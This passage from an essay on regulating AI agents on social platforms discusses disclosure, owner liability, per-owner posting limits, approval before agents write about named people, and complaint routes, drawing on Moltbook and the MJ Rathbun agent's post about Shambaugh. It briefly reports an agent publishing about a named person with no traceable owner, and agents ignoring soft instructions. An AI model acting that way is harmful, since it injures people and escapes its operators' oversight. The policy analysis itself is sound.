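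Disclosure is hard to enforce against someone willing to lie. Moltbook tried to keep people out with a puzzle meant for machines, but a person can pass the puzzle to a language model. Readers' suspicions don't prove who is an AI either. Under one of Shambaugh's posts, readers accused another commenter of being an AI, and a reply called the accusation defamation.

Shambaugh therefore also wants operators to be legally liable, and platforms to make sure people can trace an agent to its owner. But many people need anonymity, including abuse survivors and dissidents, and a register of names can leak. Moltbook, for example, left its database unsecured. A narrower rule would cover only accounts run by software, and let the platform keep the owner's name private unless a court ordered its release. Dishonest operators would still register as ordinary users, but penalties for doing so would deter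 universities and companies, which have more to lose than an anonymous hobbyist.

There is better evidence for posting limits. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared successive versions of Moltbook's instructions and found that rate limits and content filters changed agents' behaviour immediately. Agents ignored advice such as "stay on topic" until it became a step in the checklist they carried out on each visit. But limits need to apply to owners as well as accounts. The exposed database showed about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, so a cap of ten posts a day per agent would still allow the average owner 880.

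Such a cap would not have stopped MJ Rathbun, which needed only one post. An operator could instead require approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person. This would be a small burden for a coding agent, which rarely needs to write about anyone, but operators who find even brief messages a nuisance may approve everything.

People also need somewhere to complain. The Reddit moderators could go to a university, which had a committee and could discipline the researcher. Shambaugh could only appeal publicly for the agent's owner to come forward, because OpenClaw runs on private computers and no company can switch its agents off. The platform that carries an agent's posts can still suspend its account, but it should keep a copy of what it removes, since Shambaugh asked GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, not to delete the evidence.
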